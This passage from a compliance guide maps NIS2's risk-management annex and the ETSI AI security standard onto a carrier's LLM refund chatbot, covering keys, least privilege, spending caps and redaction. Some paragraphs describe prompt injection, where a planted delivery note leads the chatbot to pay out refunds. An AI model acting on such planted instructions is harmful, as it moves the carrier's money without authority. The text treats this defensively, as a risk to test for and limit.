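NCSC Ireland's *NIS2 Draft Risk Management Measures Guidance* notes that the list is a minimum that national measures have to meet. The guidance remains a draft until Ireland passes its NIS2 law.

Article 21(1) requires "appropriate and proportionate technical, operational and organisational measures", which means a level of security that fits the risk, given the state of the art, relevant European and international standards, and the cost. An organisation must also consider its size, its exposure to risk, and how likely and how severe incidents would be, including their effects on society and the economy.

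Being small does not always reduce an organisation's duty. The software firm has a fifth of the carrier's staff, but it holds credentials for every client's order system, so an intruder could do more damage there than at the carrier. The firm's size justifies having no security team on night shift, but not keeping those credentials in a file on a laptop.

Proportionality also doesn't allow a company to skip a measure. The directive's list adds "where appropriate" only to encryption and the items under (j). The carrier may decide that customers don't need a second factor to track a parcel, but it still needs a plan for incidents, however small the company is.

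### The operative words

The European Commission wrote the annex without naming products or protocols. For an LLM application, these are some of the most important phrases:

| Subject | Point | Operative words | What the software firm has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 9.1 | "adequate and effective use of cryptography" | Decide which data to encrypt, and how strongly |
| Key management | 9.2(c) | "rules on when and how to change keys" | Write down how it creates, stores, replaces and destroys keys, where appropriate |
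| Access control | 11.2.2(a) | "need-to-know, least privilege and separation of duties" | Give each person and program only the rights it needs |
| Secure development | 6.2.2(b) | "principles for engineering secure systems and secure coding principles" | Apply them to the code that checks tool calls too |
| Security testing | 6.5.2(b) | "according to a documented test methodology" | Plan its tests and keep the results |
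| Continuity | 4.1.3 | "establish continuity requirements for the network and information systems" | Decide how long the chatbot may be offline, and prepare for it |

Point 9 concerns cryptographic keys, which encrypt or sign data, so it covers the keys that protect stored conversations. An API key is closer to a program's password, so it comes under point 11.6, on authentication credentials. The phrase on key management is therefore easy to misread. A firm that answers an auditor's question about key management with only its encryption policy has left out its API keys, which could be used to run up a bill of EUR 450,000 in one night.

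Point 9.3 requires the firm to review its cryptography policy at planned intervals, taking the state of the art into account. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, of 5 December 2026, reports weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet but names no algorithms, so the firm should watch for details and consider them at its next review. Moulinos and Theocharidou's guidance for ENISA suggests reviewing the policy at least once a year and considering systems that can switch algorithms without a major rebuild.

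### What an auditor could ask for

The same non-binding guidance, published in June 2025, gives examples of evidence for the annex's requirements. Moulinos and Theocharidou warn that an authority would be very strict if it demanded every item, and that following all of their advice doesn't prove that a firm complies. The national authority decides what is enough.

They count ten written policies the firm must have besides its general security policy, including ones on access control, cryptography and security testing. A firm of 60 people can put them all in one document.

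ENISA (2025) also offers a spreadsheet, now in version 1.2, that maps the annex's requirements to national frameworks and to standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which is widely used for managing information security. If the software firm already has an ISO 27001 certificate, it can use the spreadsheet to find existing documents it might reuse. However, ENISA did not assess whether the standards fully cover the requirements, so the mapping doesn't establish that the certificate is sufficient.

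The next table labels each of the chatbot's controls by its basis in NIS2. "Explicit" means the annex describes the control in ordinary words, "inferred" means the control follows from a broader duty once the company considers its risks, and "absent" means NIS2 gives the control no clear basis. These labels are interpretations, not official categories.

| Control | Article 21(2) | Annex points | Evidence an auditor could ask for | Link |
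|---|---|---|---|---|
| User authentication | (i), (j) | 11.6, 11.7 | Sign-in logs and the rules on who needs a second factor | Explicit |
| Delegated access | (i) | 11.1, 11.2 | A register of access rights, and a test in which one customer requests another's order | Inferred |
| Key management | (i) for API keys, (h) for cryptographic keys | 11.5, 11.6 and 9.2 | An inventory of keys with their owners, and a record of the last replacement | Explicit, although the annex says "credentials" and not "API keys" |
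| Spending limits | (a), perhaps (c) | 2.1, 3.2, 4.1 | A risk assessment that covers a stolen key, and the settings of the provider account | Inferred for a stolen key, absent for an agent in a loop |
| Tool permissions | (a), (e), (i) | 2.1, 6.2, 6.5, 6.7, 6.10, 11.2 | A list of functions with the rights each one needs, and the results of prompt injection tests | Inferred |
| Logging | (b) | 3.2 | Sample entries and records of past alarms | Explicit |
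| Redaction | (e) for test data, (i) for secrets | 6.2.2(f), 11.6.2(b) | Samples of test data and logs | Explicit for test data, inferred for secrets in logs, absent for personal data in logs |
| Supplier terms | (d) | 5 | Signed contracts and the supplier register | Explicit |
| Incident response | (b), (c) | 3.1, 3.5, 3.6, 4.3 | The response plan and a report on the last exercise | Explicit |

The carrier can use the annex column as a checklist, but its own authority will apply national law.

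The inventory of keys is a good first step. Moulinos and Theocharidou recommend listing the identities that programs use as well as those of people. For each program, the list should give at least the responsible department, purpose, privilege level and next review date. They suggest reviewing all identities every quarter, or once a year for the smallest firms. The software firm's list would probably fit on one page, and staff could use it to find out whom to call when a key leaks.

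Good evidence shows that a control works, so a written policy on delegated access is not enough. In a ten-minute test, an engineer can sign in as customer 7731 and request an order that belongs to customer 4402. If the result is "not found", the auditor has seen the order system refuse the request.

### Does least privilege require user-bound access tokens?

The annex requires access policies to cover access by systems as well as people, and a recital gives applications as an example. The annex doesn't mention OAuth or require an application to act with the rights of the person using it.

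The software firm's shared service credential gives the chatbot more rights than it needs at any one time, because each conversation requires only one customer's orders and the credential lets it read everyone's. The firm could argue that the credential has no more rights than the application needs over a day, since the chatbot serves all kinds of customers and must be able to read any order.

"Least privilege" doesn't specify whether to measure need per application or per conversation, so proportionality is a better guide. A shared credential can expose every address the carrier holds, established methods can prevent this, and a small checking service in front of an old order system provides much of the benefit at a modest cost. An authority would therefore have good reason to object to a shared credential restricted only by the chatbot's own code, but much less reason to insist on user-bound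 tokens if a checking service did the same job.

### Does NIS2 require a spending cap?

Neither NIS2 nor the Implementing Regulation mentions one. The case for an implied duty starts with Article 6, whose definition of security includes the ability of systems to resist events that may compromise the availability of their services. The chatbot can't answer without paid model calls, so anyone who uses up the account's balance takes it offline for everybody. The annex requires the firm to identify single points of failure, and one account with one balance is a single point of failure. It also requires the firm to protect itself against failures of electricity and telecommunications, and model calls are just as necessary to the chatbot.

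This argument supports some limits better than others. Separate budgets for anonymous visitors, customers and staff protect availability because no group can use up another's share. A cap on the whole account can reduce availability, because a thief's spending can reach the cap and stop a chatbot that might otherwise have kept running at the firm's expense.

The case against starts with Article 6, which defines risk as "the potential for loss or disruption caused by an incident". A large bill is not by itself an incident. On this view, financial loss only measures how serious an incident was, and the law's purpose is not to protect a company's finances. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation uses financial loss this way, as one criterion for whether an incident is serious enough to report.

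The same definition also limits this objection, because it counts loss as part of the risk if an incident causes it. The theft of a provider key from the firm's server is an incident, so the firm has to include the resulting bill in its risk assessment. If an agent gets stuck in a loop but the chatbot keeps working, that probably isn't an incident, so NIS2 has little bearing on the bill, however large it is.

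For the stolen key, point 2.1.3 tells the firm to weigh the cost of a measure against its expected benefit. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a thief runs up EUR 450,000 before anyone reacts, and a cap would reduce the loss to about EUR 4,000. The expected benefit is

(450,000 − 4,000) × 0.01 = EUR 4,460 a year.

The 1% chance is a guess, but the result doesn't depend much on it. Even if the chance were one in 1,000, the benefit would be EUR 446 a year, and setting the cap takes less than an hour. The firm should also count the cost of an outage when the cap takes effect.

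So NIS2 probably requires the software firm to limit the loss from a stolen key, without requiring a hard cap. A prepaid balance without automatic top-ups could serve the same purpose. If the firm wanted no limit, it would have to write down why it accepts the remaining risk, and its management, or someone with the authority to manage such risks, would have to accept it. A spending alert has firmer support than a cap, because the annex's monitoring rules mention system resource use and alarm thresholds.

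The carrier's limit on refunds raises the same question. If a planted delivery note makes the chatbot pay out money, someone has tampered with the carrier's data or service, and NIS2 covers that risk. If a customer lies about a crushed parcel, the systems have worked as designed and the loss is ordinary fraud. A daily maximum on refunds limits both losses, so the carrier should set one whether or not the law requires it.

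### Redaction and the GDPR

Article 2(12) of NIS2 leaves the GDPR unaffected, and the directive adds little on redaction. The annex requires the firm to "sanitise and anonymise testing data" according to its risk assessment, so developers need to remove customers' details before copying conversations into a test system. Moulinos and Theocharidou suggest masking names and email addresses and deleting details such as birth dates.

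The annex has no such rule for live logs. The same guidance advises firms to avoid processing personal data in logs unnecessarily and to pseudonymise what they collect where possible, but this is not binding. The legal duty to keep a customer's address out of a log comes from the GDPR's principle of data minimisation.

Point 11.6.2(b) requires a process that keeps authentication information confidential, and a firm whose error reports contain working API keys doesn't have one. An auditor checking NIS2 compliance could therefore object to a key in the log, whereas an unnecessary postal address in the same log would mainly concern the data protection authority.

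### Prompt injection as an ordinary vulnerability

The Implementing Regulation doesn't mention AI, so the duty to guard against prompt injection has to come from general rules. The firm can derive it in four steps:

1. Point 2.1.2 requires the firm to identify and analyse its risks, taking known threats and vulnerabilities into account. Prompt injection ranks first on the OWASP list, so a risk assessment for a refund chatbot could hardly omit it.
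2. Article 6 of NIS2 defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A model's tendency to follow planted instructions fits this definition.
3. Point 6.10.3 requires a plan to mitigate a vulnerability when its potential impact justifies one. Otherwise the firm must record why the vulnerability needs no remedy.
4. No update can remove this vulnerability, so the plan has to limit the damage. For the chatbot, this means few functions, narrow rights and fixed limits on refunds.

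Some of these limits have firmer support than others. Point 6.7.2(c) requires the firm to block network communication it doesn't need, which supports restricting a server to the model provider and a few other systems. Replacing the model or rewriting the system prompt is a change to software or configuration, so point 6.4.2 requires the firm to document it and, depending on the risk, test it before it goes live.

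The weakness of a duty built from general rules is that it doesn't specify how good the defence must be. Suppose one firm tests its application with ten old attack texts and another hires testers who spend a week adapting their attacks. Both can show the auditor a documented method and a list of results. An authority would find it much easier to fault a missing risk assessment than a weak test.

### Where other guidance is more specific

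The most detailed European text is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). In *A world first* (2026), ETSI, a European standards organisation, describes it as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements for the whole life cycle of AI. The standard has 13 principles, each with numbered provisions. Under its definitions, the software firm is both a "developer" and a "system operator", and the carrier is probably a system operator too, because it offers the chatbot on its own website.

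| Subject | Implementing Regulation | EN 304 223 | Status in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system's rights in other systems | Least privilege in general | Only the permissions its functions require, after a risk assessment | Required |
| Attacks specific to AI | Not mentioned | Threat modelling that covers them | Recommended |
| Changes to the system prompt | Covered as changes to configuration | A log of changes to system prompts | Recommended |
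| Tests before launch | Security tests based on risk | Tests by the system operator, with the developer's support | Required |
| Major updates | Tests based on risk before a change goes live | A new round of security tests, as for a new model | Recommended |
| Limits on use | Monitoring of system resources | Controls against attacks through an API offered to outsiders, such as rate limits | Required of developers |

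"Required" here means that a company can't claim to meet the standard without the control. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or a law refers to it, but Article 21(1) of NIS2 requires companies to take relevant European standards into account. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard, so an authority can now reasonably ask a firm with a refund chatbot whether the firm has considered it.

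The standard also has gaps. Its introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but the examples in its provision on threat modelling are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. Those attacks tamper with a model's training data or reveal what was in it. The software firm doesn't train a model, so the examples miss its main problem. The provision on rate limits is meant to stop outsiders from copying or poisoning a model, and this standard doesn't require a spending cap either.

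ETSI requires developers to tell the system operator about any AI security threat they find but cannot resolve. This would help the carrier more than anything in the annex, because the software firm would have to explain to the carrier that planted text can mislead the chatbot, and the carrier could set its refund limits accordingly.

The British government's voluntary code of practice covers similar topics. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the European standard builds on that code and on earlier guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. Sotiropoulos's implementation guide for the code is easier to apply than the standard because it works through examples. A firm that sells in both Britain and the EU can use one set of documents for the code and the standard, but neither replaces the annex.

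The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* on 22 June 2026. AI customers are organisations that use AI services, platforms or applications. They include both the carrier, which uses the software firm's chatbot, and the software firm, which uses the provider's model.

The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines are most useful for supplier terms. They advise customers to read a provider's audit report for gaps that matter to their own use, check that the provider fixes critical findings, and look at the companies the provider relies on. NIS2 only requires the carrier to consider its direct suppliers, so it could ignore the model provider and still comply, but it would not be following the guidelines. Other parts of the guidelines are too general to test. For example, they advise companies to establish a process for evaluating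 providers but don't specify which answers should cause concern.

### Recording what does not apply

The annex attaches "where appropriate", "where applicable" or "to the extent feasible" to many of its requirements. If the software firm decides that one of these doesn't apply, Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation requires it to document its reasoning "in a comprehensible manner". The European Commission prescribes no form, so a few plain sentences will do. For the rule on logging physical access and environmental events, the firm could write:

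*We own no server rooms. Our cloud host controls who enters its data centres and monitors their temperature, and its yearly audit report covers both. We will reconsider this if we buy our own servers.*

The firm should add a date and the name of the person who decided. "Not relevant to us" would be too short, because a reader couldn't check it.

Many requirements, including the one to assign access rights by least privilege, have no such qualifier. The firm can't set these aside, but if it is too small to meet one as written, it may take another measure that achieves the same purpose. Point 2.3, for example, requires an independent review of the firm's security by someone outside the reviewed team's line of authority. If everyone who understands the refund code reports to the same manager, the firm could pay an outside engineer to review it.

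A company should also distinguish "not applicable" from "not done yet". Under Article 21(4) of NIS2, a company that finds it doesn't comply with one of the ten measures must correct this without undue delay. If it lists multi-factor authentication for administrators as "planned for next year", it is admitting that it doesn't yet comply, and it should have a good explanation for the delay.

NIS2 itself doesn't require the carrier to keep such a record, although national law may. Keeping one is still worthwhile, because an authority will probably ask only after a suspected breach, and by then a reason from last year is more convincing than one from last week. Three rows of the carrier's record could look like this:

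| Control | Article 21(2) | Decision | Reason | Evidence | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication for customers | (j) | Only before a refund to a new bank account | A thief with a stolen password could see one customer's parcels but could not redirect her money | The sign-in rules and a test with a new bank account | In a year, or after a thief takes over an account |
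| Access to orders on the customer's behalf | (i) | Applied in full | A shared credential could expose every customer's address | A test in which customer 7731 requests customer 4402's order and gets "not found" | After every change to the order system |
| Cap on spending for model calls | (a) | Not applicable | The software firm holds the account and pays the bill | The contract with the software firm | When the contract changes |

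The last row is correct only while the software firm pays for the model. If the carrier opened its own account with the provider, it would need a cap before making its first API call.
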